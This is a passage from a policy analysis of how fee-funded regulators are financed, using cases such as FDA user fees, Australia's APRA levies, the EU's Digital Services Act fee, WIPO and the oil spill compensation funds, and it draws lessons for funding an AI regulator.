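| First 2% | 100% | 0% |
| From 2% to 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Beyond 10% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a provider has approved costs of €100 million and traffic is 12% below forecast, so it collects €88 million. It bears the first €2 million of the shortfall and 30% of the next €8 million, for a total loss of €4.4 million. The airlines pay the other €7.6 million, normally through a higher unit rate two years later. If traffic were 12% above forecast, the provider would keep €4.4 million and return €7.6 million.

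The provider therefore needs cash while it waits, but it can't lose more than 4.4% of its approved costs to a fall in traffic. Airlines' bills also stay fairly steady, because small forecast errors don't change the next rate.

This formula suits a company that provides a service, since it rewards the company for handling more flights and encourages it to cut costs when traffic is low. It suits a regulator badly because the bands put the whole of a small loss on the provider, and a cautious new safety rule is likely to cause a small loss. If the $10 million regulator adopted a rule that shrank its industry by 5%, it would lose $290,000 under the bands, compared with $500,000 under a fixed levy. If the rule shrank the industry by 2%, the regulator would lose $200,000 under either system.

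The European rules don't apply this risk to the national authorities that supervise air traffic control, whose costs can be recovered in full whatever the traffic. Other regulators could do the same and use bands only to decide when to change the fee. For example, the reserve might absorb any difference of up to 2%, with larger differences going into the next year's rate.

### What to do with a surplus

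A fixed budget separates the regulator from growth only if the regulator can't save up the extra income and spend it later. Suppose it charges a fixed fee rate, spends $10 million a year and keeps whatever is left. Its fees start at $10 million and grow with the industry by 10% a year:

$10 million + $11 million + $12.1 million + $13.3 million + $14.6 million = $61 million.

The regulator spends $50 million over the five years and ends with $11 million more than it started with, which is over a year's budget. With no growth, it would have saved nothing. It still gains every dollar that growth adds to its fees, even though its yearly spending looks independent of the industry. It can spend the savings in the next term or use them to keep operating during a dispute with the legislature.

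If the same regulator started with $2 million in reserve and had a ceiling of $3 million, it could keep only $1 million of the $11 million. The ceiling should be a number of weeks of approved spending, because a ceiling set as a share of fee income would rise in a boom, just when the regulator had the most money to save.

Since fiscal 2010, FDA's appropriation has covered all the drug fees it collects, so only the reserve ceiling limits a surplus. The ceiling varies by program. FDA must lower generic-drug fees once the reserve passes 12 weeks, according to its *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). For animal drugs, the floor is 12 weeks and the ceiling is falling from 22 weeks to 16, according to FDA's *Animal Drug User Fee Rates and Payment Procedures for Fiscal Year 2027*.

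A refund returns money above the ceiling to the firms that paid it, including any that have since left the industry, but the regulator has to work out each firm's share. Lowering the next year's fee is simpler, but it gives some of the money to newcomers and can make fees less stable. FDA had to credit excess revenue to the industry this way for fiscal 2017, and its main application fee fell by more than 14%, to $2.04 million, as Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Forced Down For FY 2017 Due To Refund Provision* reports.

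The surplus can also go to the treasury. The US Mint, which makes the country's coins and funds itself from its earnings, sent between $388 million and $825 million a year to the Treasury from fiscal 2006 to 2010, according to GAO. Then metal prices rose, demand for coins fell and the government stopped making $1 coins for circulation. In 2011 the Mint suspended the transfers from its circulating coins and began building its own reserves. By August 2013 it held $377.5 million, enough to cover the cost of making those coins for about a year.

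The best way for a regulator to return a surplus is usually to lower the fee. Transferring the surplus to the treasury keeps the money away from the regulator but gives the government a reason to want the industry to grow, as in Texas. The regulator can spread the return of a large surplus over two or three years so that the fee doesn't drop suddenly and then rise sharply.

### The next renewal of the drug fees

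FDA's authority to collect drug fees ends on September 30, 2027. The agency has spent more than a year negotiating the terms for fiscal 2028 to 2032 with the companies that pay the fees. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that FDA published the proposal in August 2026 and took comments until October 16. FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), and Congress then has to pass a new law.

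The proposal would cut the base by a net $48.3 million, about 3% of the fiscal 2027 base. It would limit the workload adjustment and end the additions for hiring and retention and for new positions. It would also allow a lower target starting in fiscal 2030 if an independent assessment finds savings. Akin Gump says the assessment would cover the whole program, with a report due by March 2029, so the budget would be reviewed in the middle of its term.

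The reserve ceiling would fall from 14 weeks to 12, but FDA and the companies disagreed about how fast. According to FDA's (2026) minutes of an April meeting, the companies expected 13 weeks for fiscal 2028, while FDA had proposed 14 weeks that year, 13 in fiscal 2029 and 12 from fiscal 2030. Lowering the ceiling is in effect a one-time refund to the companies, and their fees go back up when it ends. FDA warned that a quick cut could force it to lower fees sharply in 2028, just as it was hiring again, and then raise them rapidly.

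These minutes show how closely the payers examine the budget. Representatives of two trade associations and of companies such as Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex questioned how FDA had adjusted project costs for inflation and persuaded it to list the software licences for recording staff time as a separate cost. Consumer groups had their own meetings with FDA. At the one on April 20, FDA presented an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and transparency (FDA, 2026).

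Negotiation gives the firms some certainty and provides the FDA with allies who want it to have enough reviewers. BIO, a trade association, supports the agreement and has called for Congress to pass it by the deadline. But negotiation also gives the firms influence over a regulator, even one whose funding doesn't depend on any single firm or on their sales. An agency that knows it will need the industry's support in the fourth year of a five-year budget may become more careful about offending the industry in the third.

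It is hard to tell how much of the latest cut came from industry pressure. Eglovitch (2025), in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*, reports that FDA's own commissioner, Marty Makary, opened the talks by saying he wanted lower fees because, he argued, the fees kept out small companies and individual inventors.

### When the authority runs out

A multi-year law expires all at once. In 2022 the Senate was still printing the letters recommending renewal two days before the deadline (Congressional Record, 2022), and the President signed the renewal on September 30, the last day of the old term.

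FDA's authority to charge makers of over-the-counter drugs expired at the end of September 2025, during the dispute over government spending. Congress renewed it in November, in the same law that reopened the government. FDA's notice about the yearly factory fee came on March 18, 2026, nearly six months into the year the fee was meant to pay for.

The factory fee then rose by almost 150% for fiscal 2027, from $19,188 to $47,891, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The program's base revenue rose by only 11.5%, so most of the increase must have come from other adjustments or a change in the number of payers. It would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the lapse.

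If Congress missed the 2027 deadline for renewing prescription drug fees, a reserve at the 14-week ceiling could pay for the fee-funded work until about January 7, 2028, provided FDA could still spend it. A 12-week reserve would last until about December 24. That is a reason not to lower the ceiling in years when the fee authority expires. A clause that keeps the old formula in force for up to a year if the legislature hasn't finished renewing the fees would be better protection, with the rate still recalculated to match approved spending.

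### When the budget goes out of date

A five-year budget depends on a guess about what the regulator will be doing in the fifth year. FDA's 2022 fee formula assumed that its staff would grow. By fiscal 2026, FDA expected the payroll it pays from drug fees to fall from $972 million to $910 million, but the formula still raised the target revenue by 5%. Payroll was falling partly because FDA was moving support staff into shared offices.

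The extra money went into the reserve. FDA forecast that it would have $522 million available at the end of fiscal 2026, enough for 17 weeks of operations. The ceiling for the next year was $429 million, so FDA expected to lower the fees for fiscal 2027. RAPS reports that the application fee fell by 1.7% and the product fee by 5.7%, although the base rose by almost 6%. The ceiling seems to have lowered the fees as intended, though the fee per product also depends on how many products FDA expects to charge for.

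Returning the money creates another problem if the regulator needs to rehire. FDA (2026) explained at a February meeting that, under the new proposal, it would compare its actual payroll with a target each year and hold the difference in the reserve for reviewers' pay alone. Money it didn't spend on shared services would instead help lower the fees. The payroll set-aside is sensible as long as it has an end date. Without one, a regulator could hold a large sum for jobs it never fills.

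Funding for European air traffic control failed more suddenly. Countries had drawn up their plans for 2020 to 2024 before the pandemic, which cut traffic by more than half in 2020. With traffic 55% below forecast, a provider with costs of €100 million would have borne €4.4 million of the lost revenue under the bands. Airlines would have owed the other €50.6 million two years later, while many of them were struggling to survive. In November 2020, the European Commission adopted a special regulation that made countries redo their plans and let airlines repay the losses over five to seven years.

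A budget for AI supervision could go out of date just as fast. A five-year budget approved in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would still be running today. Three years is probably a better term for an AI regulator. The law could also let an outside body reopen the budget early after a serious accident or a large change in the work the law requires. Growth in the industry's revenue shouldn't be a trigger, just as it shouldn't trigger an emergency increase in a cap.

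### When the government takes the reserve

Legislators can take away a regulator's reserve. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC a reserve fund that it could spend without a yearly appropriation. The SEC could deposit up to $50 million a year in registration fees, and the balance could not exceed $100 million. It used the fund mainly for technology. In July 2025, the same law that cut the CFPB's cap abolished the fund and sent the remaining money to the Treasury's general fund.

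The SEC lost its reserve even though the reserve had a ceiling and a clear source of income. As with a cap, the law can make closing a reserve harder but can't prevent it. The law could require that the balance go back to the firms as lower fees if the legislature ever closes the reserve, which would give the firms a reason to object if a later legislature tried to take the money. Keeping the reserve no larger than the regulator can justify also helps. A fund that holds ten weeks' spending, with a published calculation behind it, is easier to defend than one that holds a year's.

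## Let someone other than the regulator set the fee

A reserve ceiling or a fixed budget protects the public only if the regulator can't change it at will. Many fee-funded regulators set their own fees. Whether giving that job to someone else works as a safeguard depends on which part of the job is transferred.

Setting a fee involves four decisions:

1. The spending total is the amount the regulator may spend in the period.
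2. The fee formula defines the fee base and divides the total among the firms.
3. The yearly rate is the result of putting this year's total and forecast into the formula.
4. Collection means billing firms, checking their figures, chasing late payers and holding the money.

### Which decisions to take away

Suppose a regulator has a budget of $10 million and charges 1% on industry sales of $1 billion. Sales then double.

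| Arrangement | What the regulator can spend |
|---|---|
| The legislature fixes the rate at 1% and the regulator keeps what it collects | $20 million |
| The regulator sets its own total and rate | Up to $20 million without raising the rate |
| A ministry sets the total at $10 million, and the regulator calculates the rate and returns any surplus | $10 million |
| A ministry sets the total at $10 million, but the regulator chooses the rate and keeps any surplus | $10 million, plus up to $10 million saved for later |

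The regulator has to give up control of the total and the freedom to keep a surplus. It can then safely calculate the rate and send the bills itself, as it does in the third arrangement, where it gains nothing from the industry's growth. This is probably cheaper than paying another body to learn the industry's figures. Taking away the regulator's say over its fee is not enough, because in the first arrangement it has no say and its budget still doubles with the industry.

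If the total is fixed, a regulator that controls the formula can't use it to raise more money for itself, but it can shift fees from one firm to another. In the earlier example of three AI developers sharing a $10 million bill, switching from revenue shares to equal shares would save the largest developer $2.67 million a year. A regulator that was afraid of losing that developer could make the switch to keep it. A regulator that collects the fees can also do a firm a smaller favour by accepting its low sales figure without checking it, which leaves the other firms to pay the difference.

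### Who should decide instead

A formula written into law works well for dividing the regulator's costs among firms, because they know in advance how they will be charged and can't reargue the method every year. But it works badly for setting the total, because legislatures seldom revise fee laws and no index can account for new kinds of work.

A ministry can review the regulator's workload each year and adjust the total raised in fees to match, but it belongs to a government that also wants jobs and tax revenue from the industry. A second agency may understand the regulator's field better and face less electoral pressure, although whoever appoints its head can quickly change its attitude.

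An independent panel of, say, auditors and former regulators on fixed terms would have the least to gain from the industry's growth. But it would depend on the regulator for most of its information, and a government that disliked its figure could ignore it. To guard against that, the figure could stand unless the ministry or legislature publishes reasons for changing it. The panel should also be paid a fixed sum, because a percentage of the fees would give it a stake in the industry's growth. The independent assessment in the proposed US drug-fee agreement is a limited version of this approach.

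### Australia: the government sets the levy

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, which together hold about A$10.1 trillion in assets. APRA's *Cost recovery implementation statement 2026* (2026) describes how the government and the agency share the work:

1. The government decides APRA's funding for the coming year in its budget, usually by May.
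2. APRA adds any levies it under-collected in the current year, or subtracts any it over-collected.
3. It divides the result among the industries according to how much staff time each one takes.
4. The Treasury publishes the proposed levies and asks for comments.
5. A minister sets the rates, along with a minimum and maximum for part of the levy.
6. APRA collects the money.

The Australian Treasury (2026) took comments from May 25 to June 14 on the levies for the year beginning in July 2026. Those levies are 5.2% higher than the year before.

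| Levies to pay for | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| APRA | A$243.0 million | A$253.3 million |
| Tax office | A$37.2 million | A$41.6 million |
| Other bodies | A$2.4 million | A$2.4 million |
| **Total** | **A$282.6 million** | **A$297.3 million** |

APRA's ordinary operating costs fall by 2.4%. Its share of the levies still rises, partly because it expects less income from other sources, but mainly because the government added A$8.3 million for secure systems that let staff see classified intelligence and respond to cyber and geopolitical threats. A budget meant to follow the regulator's work should grow roughly this way, with someone outside the regulator approving a specific task and its cost.

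Most firms pay a levy with two parts, each a percentage of their assets. One part covers the cost of supervising individual firms and has a maximum, which is A$8.5 million for a bank. The other covers work on the whole financial system and has no maximum. A bank with A$100 billion in assets pays A$2.8 million, and one with A$800 billion pays A$14.5 million, about five times as much for eight times the assets. Banks with more than A$100 billion in assets pay 79% of the bank levy, but even the A$800 billion bank pays less than 5% of all the levies, far below Washington Mutual's share of its supervisor's budget.

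APRA still sets some charges itself, such as the A$110,000 fee to authorise a new bank. The law requires these charges to be reasonably related to APRA's costs. These and similar charges bring in A$8.9 million of APRA's A$272.1 million in revenue, too little to give it much of a stake in approving more banks.

The consultation comes after the government's budget has settled how much APRA will get, as the Australian Government (2025) explained when it set the previous year's levies. Firms can comment on how the levies affect each industry. This timing protects the total from last-minute lobbying, but a firm with evidence of waste has to raise it months earlier, in the ordinary debate over the national budget.

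APRA returns levies that it over-collects, but it keeps money it was allowed to spend and didn't, adding it to its reserves. Those savings don't depend on the industry's growth, but APRA could still gain if its costs are overestimated. It monitors the reserves to keep them from growing too large.

The other weak point is that the levies pay for work outside APRA. The tax office's A$41.6 million covers tasks such as running a register of lost pension accounts, and that part of the levies is growing almost three times as fast as the part that funds APRA. A government that finds it convenient to pay for other agencies this way acquires an interest in the levies, as Texas did with its securities fees. The interest is smaller in Australia because the sums are fixed in advance for named tasks, so a boom in bank assets doesn't increase them.

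### American audit regulation: a second agency approves the budget

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors, draws up its own budget and fee, but neither takes effect until the SEC approves it. The total fee may not exceed the board's "recoverable budget expenses", so a stock market boom can't bring in more than the budget allows. Public companies pay most of the fee and broker-dealers pay the rest.

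The review takes most of a year, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). In March 2025 the PCAOB described its plans for 2026, and the SEC replied with general guidance. The board then sent a preliminary budget, which SEC staff examined program by program. The SEC sent its formal response on November 26, later than its own deadline because of the government shutdown. The board adopted a final budget on December 19, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026.

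The PCAOB cut its budget by 9.4%, from $399.7 million for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The fee fell further, from $375.9 million to $306 million, probably because the board had money left over from 2025. The board planned to end 2026 with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier. In November 2026 it adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

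The SEC also put pressure on the board members' pay. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the PCAOB's budget in 2007 because he thought the salaries were too high, and in July 2025 he said he expected the SEC to look at them again. The board offered a 20% cut in October, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The final budget cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42%, to about $317,000.

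These cuts may have removed waste or been a way to weaken audit regulation. Christina Ho, a departing board member, said the PCAOB had padded its budgets and had spent on average over 7% less than budgeted since 2018. In 2025 it spent about 6% less than budgeted, so the 2026 budget was only about 4% below actual 2025 spending, which suggests that the first round of cuts removed mostly slack. The $350 million for 2027 would be about 7% below 2025 spending, before inflation, and is more likely to affect inspections.

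The SEC had motives besides saving money. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026), the SEC's chairman called the budget a first step in "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" and said he wanted fewer unnecessarily complex regulations. The SEC already has to approve the board's auditing standards, and its power over the budget gives it a second way to shape policy, one that attracts less notice than rejecting a standard.

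The White House budget office also affects what the PCAOB can spend, because it applies automatic federal spending cuts to the board even though the board's money comes from fees. For 2026 the cuts held back 5.7% of the budget, or $20.6 million. The board gets the money a year later, so the main effect is a delay.

### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 leaves far more to the regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It estimates its own costs for the coming year, writes the detailed formula, calculates the fees and collects them.

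The law sets the principles. The fees must cover the estimated cost of supervision, each service's share must be proportionate to its users, and no provider may owe more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Before applying the cap, the Commission calculates roughly

basic fee = estimated cost × the service's users ÷ users of all the supervised services.

If the cap prevents a provider from paying its full share, the other providers make up the difference. A provider that makes a loss has a cap of zero and pays nothing. Suppose supervision costs €10 million and there are three platforms:

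| Platform | Monthly users | Net income | Basic fee | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €30 billion | €5 million | €15 million | €9.5 million |
| B | 100 million | €1 billion | €2.5 million | €0.5 million | €0.5 million |
| C | 100 million | Loss | €2.5 million | €0 | €0 |

Platform A has half the users and pays 95% of the cost. CCIA (2023), a technology trade association, objected when the Commission published its draft rules, arguing that services should not have to cover amounts above another service's cap. The objection has some merit, since a loss-making platform can need as much supervision as a profitable one. But if the other platforms didn't cover those amounts, taxpayers would have to.

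The cap also makes the regulator depend on its most profitable payers. If platform A's profit fell to €10 billion, its cap would be €5 million and the three fees would raise only €5.5 million. In practice, the European Commission is far from such a shortfall. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the fees charged in 2025 at €54.8 million. To cover that under the cap, the paying providers need a combined net income of only about €110 billion.

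A fee cap based on profit could cause more trouble for an AI regulator. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Under the cap, OpenAI would owe nothing for ChatGPT while the company was losing money, however many Europeans used the product. If every leading developer were losing money, a regulator that relied on such a fee would have no income.

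Because this is a budget-first fee, the Commission has little to gain from growth in the number of users. It could gain by overestimating its costs, but a true-up limits this. Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission charged €58.2 million at the end of 2024 for its work in 2025. It spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired 80 new staff later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million is included in the calculation for 2027, so the firms wait about two years for their credit.

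### How the fee ended up in court

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023, over how the Commission had counted users. Platforms count users differently, and some wanted to keep their figures confidential. The Commission therefore took data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It attached that method to the decisions that set the firms' fees.

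Those decisions were *implementing acts*, which apply existing rules. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for the fee in a *delegated act*, which adds to the law. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then object before the act takes effect.

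On September 10, 2025, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled both firms' fee decisions. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But they held that the user count was an essential part of the fee, so the method for counting users had to be set out in a delegated act. The Commission's existing delegated act named only three possible sources for the count: figures the firms had reported, information the Commission had requested, and anything else available to it.

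The Commission argued that a detailed method would need updating from year to year and might reveal business secrets. The judges rejected both arguments. They noted that the published method didn't contain the confidential data, so moving the method to a different kind of act would reveal nothing new.

TikTok and Meta did not get their money back. The court had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it worried that refunds would leave the Commission without the means to supervise platforms. It kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission could correct the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

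The Commission appealed to the EU's highest court, as MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* reported in January 2026. The judgments probably can't become final while the appeals continue, so the 12 months should not have started yet. Instead of appealing, the Commission could have added a counting method to its existing delegated act, an option described in a legal note by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

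Meanwhile, the Commission has kept charging fees despite continued lawsuits from firms. By the end of March 2026 there were 11 cases, including the two appeals. Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando had also sued, and TikTok had filed a new case in February against its latest fee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees* (2026). All the firms had still paid their 2025 fees by the deadline.

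In August there was still no clear method for counting users, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*. This affects smaller services too, because the number of users also determines whether a platform passes the 45 million threshold and comes under the Commission's supervision. The Commission did add platforms to the group of payers in 2026, starting with WhatsApp in January, followed by Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August.

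The deciding issue in the case was who gets a say in the formula. The law gave national experts, Parliament and the Council a chance to examine it, but the Commission chose a type of legal act that denied them that chance for the part that determined each firm's bill. A designer who wants outside control of the formula should extend that control to how to measure the fee base as well as how to divide the bill.

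The law should also state what happens to the fees during a lawsuit. If it let the regulator keep collecting them and gave a credit to any firm that won, courts would not have to improvise a solution, as the General Court did. US law protects the regulator's funding more strongly by barring courts from reviewing the SEC's fee rate, but this leaves a firm with no remedy if the SEC miscalculates.

### Pressure on whoever approves the total

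If someone other than the regulator sets the total raised in fees, the industry may just lobby them instead. Firms that want weak supervision can go to the minister or the agency that approves the budget. The PCAOB's budget fell quickly when the chairman of the agency that approves it wanted it cut.

A government may have a larger stake in an industry's growth than the regulator did. Suppose it collects taxes worth 5% of the industry's $1 billion in annual sales, or $50 million a year. If a safety rule cuts sales by 5%, the government loses $2.5 million a year, five times what a regulator funded by a fixed 1% levy on sales would lose.

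However, the approving body usually gains nothing from the fees. The SEC's own budget is the same whether the PCAOB collects $376 million or $306 million, so the SEC can reject a padded budget or approve a bigger one without losing money. The government has a stake in the industry's growth through tax revenue no matter who approves the regulator's budget, and it can already press the regulator through appointments and new laws. Letting another body set the fee removes the regulator's stake in growth without adding to the government's, though it gives the government one more way to apply pressure.

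Pressure on the regulator is also easier to see when it comes through an annual budget decision, because anyone can compare the new figure with the last one. A regulator with a stake in growth can go easy on firms in hundreds of inspections that outsiders never hear about.

Separation is worth having for these reasons, but it doesn't ensure that the regulator gets enough money. In the latest budgets, APRA's levy funding rises by 4.2% and the PCAOB's budget falls by 3.3%. Neither approving body profits from growth in the fees, so the difference probably has more to do with what each government wants from its regulator than with the design of the fee.

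Three rules would make the approving body's power harder to abuse. The body should receive none of the fee money. If it misses its deadline, the regulator's budget from the previous year should continue. It should also have to publish an estimate of the regulator's workload with every decision, so that outsiders can tell whether a cut would reduce waste or inspections.

Board pay is harder to deal with. An outside reviewer ought to be able to stop a board from overpaying itself, since the board is unlikely to stop itself. But the power to halve members' salaries also puts pressure on them when they decide how strict to be. The law could let the reviewer change only future members' pay, which would save less money in the first few years but give sitting members less reason to please the reviewer.

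## Learn from international bodies that have no legislature

A national regulator has a parliament that can oblige firms to pay the fee and a treasury that can often cover a shortfall in a bad year. An international body has only a treaty and the governments that signed it, and any of those governments can pay late or leave. Several such bodies have still raised money from industry for decades, using weaker versions of the institutions that national regulators rely on.

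### Substitutes for a parliament and a treasury

| In one country | In an international body | Main weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature approves spending | An assembly of member states approves it | It has few ways to make a state pay |
| The treasury controls payments and can cover shortfalls | Financial regulations control payments, and outside auditors check them afterwards | Nobody has tax revenue to cover a shortfall |
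| A statute sets the rules for fees | The treaty sets them | Changing a treaty can take years |

A treaty can settle a good deal in advance. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets an inventor seek patents in many countries with one application. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva with 194 member states, runs the system. Article 57 of the treaty, as published by WIPO, contains these rules:

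- Fees should normally cover all the costs of running the system.
- If a year ends in deficit, the member states make up the difference, unless the assembly finds another way to cover it for the time being. Each state's share depends partly on how many applications come from it.
- A state that is two years late with this money loses its vote, unless it has an exceptional and unavoidable reason.
- If the members don't adopt a budget in time, the previous year's budget continues.
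- The country that hosts WIPO lends it money when its working capital runs short, and has a seat on the executive committee for as long as it has that duty.
- The assembly chooses the auditors.

These rules provide a fee based on costs, a backstop and protection against late budgets. The backstop is weaker than a treasury because it depends on states agreeing to pay more after a bad year, and the article's only penalty for refusing is the loss of a vote.

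WIPO's director general drafts the budget, and a committee of member states reviews it before the full assemblies decide. The committee can amend the draft, but its changes for 2026–27 were small. Those WIPO lists include an extra sentence about evaluation and the transfer of three performance indicators to another part of the document. The harder arguments were about policy and transparency. According to *No Breakthroughs at WIPO*, the United States wanted to delete every reference to the UN's development goals, but most countries insisted on keeping them. China, Brazil and Canada asked for more detail on how WIPO's staff move money within and between departments, and did not get it. The assemblies approved the budget in July 2025, as WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance* records.

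Members can also block a budget. Managing IP's *WIPO General Assemblies fail to agree budget* describes a year in which they did so and had to plan an extraordinary session for December. Because the old budget continues during a deadlock, WIPO's spending is frozen. That is much better than a shutdown, but it still suits a state that wants WIPO to shrink, since inflation reduces what the frozen budget can buy.

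The auditors check spending only after it has happened. Indonesia's national audit board did this for 2025. In WIPO's *Report by the External Auditor on the Financial Statements* (2026), the board found that WIPO had used its money for the purposes the assembly intended and had dealt with 88% of the auditors' recommendations from the past five years. Unlike a finance ministry, which can refuse to release money, an auditor can only report that WIPO should not have spent it, so the control works only if the member states act on the report.

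### Patent and trademark fees at WIPO

WIPO expects income of 945 million Swiss francs (CHF) for 2026 and 2027 together, according to its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*. Fees for patents, trademarks and designs bring in 96% of that, and patent applications alone bring in 76%. Member states pay CHF 35.2 million, less than 4%. The largest contributors, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, each pay CHF 1.14 million a year. If the United States stopped paying, WIPO would lose about a quarter of one percent of its income.

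WIPO's approved budget for the two years is CHF 885.1 million, but it can rise by CHF 341,870 for every 1,000 patent applications above the forecast. WIPO expects 560,100 applications, so 10% more would allow about CHF 19 million of extra spending, or 2.2% of the budget. The elasticity of the budget with respect to patent applications is therefore about 0.2.

But income rises much faster than the budget. The average application brings in about CHF 1,280, and an unexpected one adds only CHF 342 to what WIPO may spend. Most of the money from a boom therefore goes into the surplus, and WIPO's stake in growth depends on what happens to that surplus.

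Under its *Revised Policy on Reserves* (2024), WIPO aims to hold reserves equal to about 22% of two years' spending, or a little over five months' worth. On the current budget that would be about CHF 195 million. WIPO can propose spending any excess, but only on one-off projects, so that a good year doesn't pay for permanent staff. The assemblies decide whether to approve these proposals.

In practice the excess has become very large. WIPO (2026) reports net assets of CHF 884.3 million at the end of 2025, almost exactly equal to its current two-year budget. WIPO could not spend all of this, because it includes land and buildings. Still, the surplus for 2024 and 2025 alone was CHF 224.5 million, including CHF 98.1 million in investment gains. WIPO also spent 9% less than its budget, mainly by leaving jobs vacant.

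The international trademark system, by contrast, divides any surplus from its fees equally among its member states, unless they decide otherwise. Those governments therefore have a stake in the growth of trademarks, as Texas does in its securities fees.

WIPO openly seeks more business. In its 2026–27 budget, it promises to help its fee-earning services in their "effort to drive growth and revenue" and funds more marketing. This is less worrying than it would be at a regulator, because promoting intellectual property is part of WIPO's job, and national and regional patent offices decide whether to grant a patent.

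High fee income also keeps governments' dues low. WIPO has not raised dues for at least 25 years, and Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported a proposal to cut them by 10%. Governments would therefore save little by withholding money from WIPO.

But they still control it through the fee. In 2004 WIPO expected to be CHF 70 million short over two years, because inventors were filing about 30,000 fewer applications than it had forecast. It asked to raise the filing fee by 12%, from CHF 1,400 to CHF 1,570. The United States, Japan, South Korea and associations of patent lawyers opposed the increase, and the assembly rejected it, according to *WIPO Proposal for PCT Fee Increase rejected* (Scherer, 2004).

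The countries whose inventors paid most of the fees opposed the increase. American inventors filed about 45,000 applications a year at the time, compared with about 1,000 from Chinese inventors. The head of the US patent office complained that less than a third of each fee went towards running the patent system. Many developing countries supported the increase because they were afraid of losing WIPO's technical assistance.

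Several delegates, from both rich and poor countries, told Scherer that WIPO depended so much on patent fees that it behaved as if it served a private constituency. The episode partly supports their view, since the fee payers' objections prevailed. But the payers won through their governments' votes in the assembly, against the position of WIPO's staff.

### The oil spill levy

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds compensate people for financial losses from oil tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance doesn't cover the damage. They charge oil companies a fee that is very nearly budget-first. Under the treaty, the assembly of member states estimates the year's spending and income, then decides how much to collect, if anything (IOPC Funds, *Assessment of Contributions*, 1997).

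Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to pay. In November 2025 the assembly of the main fund decided to collect £8 million for administration and smaller claims. Companies had received 1.445 billion tonnes in 2024, so the rate was

£8,000,000 ÷ 1,445,223,684 tonnes = £0.0055355 per tonne.

A company that received 10 million tonnes therefore owed about £55,000.

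The levy depends on the fund's costs and existing balances. The assembly collected nothing for general costs in 2020, £12.2 million for 2021 and £5.5 million for 2022 (IOPC Funds, 2025). The fund can tolerate such swings because it holds working capital, which the assembly raised to £19 million for 2026, about three times the yearly administrative budget (IOPC Funds, *The November 2025 sessions of the governing bodies*, 2025).

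Each large spill has its own account, and the assembly charges companies according to how much oil they received in the year before the spill. In early 2026, for example, companies had to pay £6.5 million towards a 2018 spill in the Netherlands, based on the oil they had received in 2017. A company can't lower its share by receiving less oil after the accident, and the fund doesn't gain if the oil trade grows.

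When the fund has settled every claim from a spill, it returns what is left, with interest, in proportion to what each company paid. It collected £118 million after the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999 and gave back £51.2 million. After the *Nakhodka* spill in 1997 it returned almost half of the £78 million it had collected. Refunds can take a long time. Companies paid for the *Erika* claims between 2000 and 2003 and got their refunds in 2012 and 2014.

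The funds have also had to deal with a dominant payer. When a smaller fund, set up to provide extra compensation, raised its first levy, companies in Japan had received 31.64% of the oil that counted towards it. A temporary rule capped any one country's share at 20%, and companies elsewhere paid the difference. The cap ended once the fund had enough members to make it unnecessary, with total oil receipts above a billion tonnes.

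By November 2025, companies had paid 99.58% of everything the main fund had ever charged. The fund bills them directly, and a government owes the money only if it has volunteered to pay it. So a government that is in financial trouble or angry with the fund can't simply withhold the money.

It can hold back information, though. The fund relies on governments to report which companies received oil and how much. In November 2025, 29 member states and one autonomous territory had not sent their reports for 2024. Eight states were missing at least five years of reports, and two had never sent any. If a state with 2% of the oil doesn't report it, everyone else pays about 2% more.

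The assembly has responded by letting the fund bill companies based on estimates when reports are missing. It also delays compensation to government bodies in any state whose reports or payments are more than two years late. In September 2025 the fund warned 16 states that this rule applied to them.

The delay is a good penalty because it holds back something the state may badly need, and the fund can impose it on its own. It works less well against a landlocked state or one far from the tanker routes, which has little to lose. The fund's record shows that an international body can bill an industry for an amount fixed in advance. But the fund doesn't tell tankers how to operate, so its record can't show whether governments would cooperate as well with a body that restrained their companies.

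### A charge on every carbon credit

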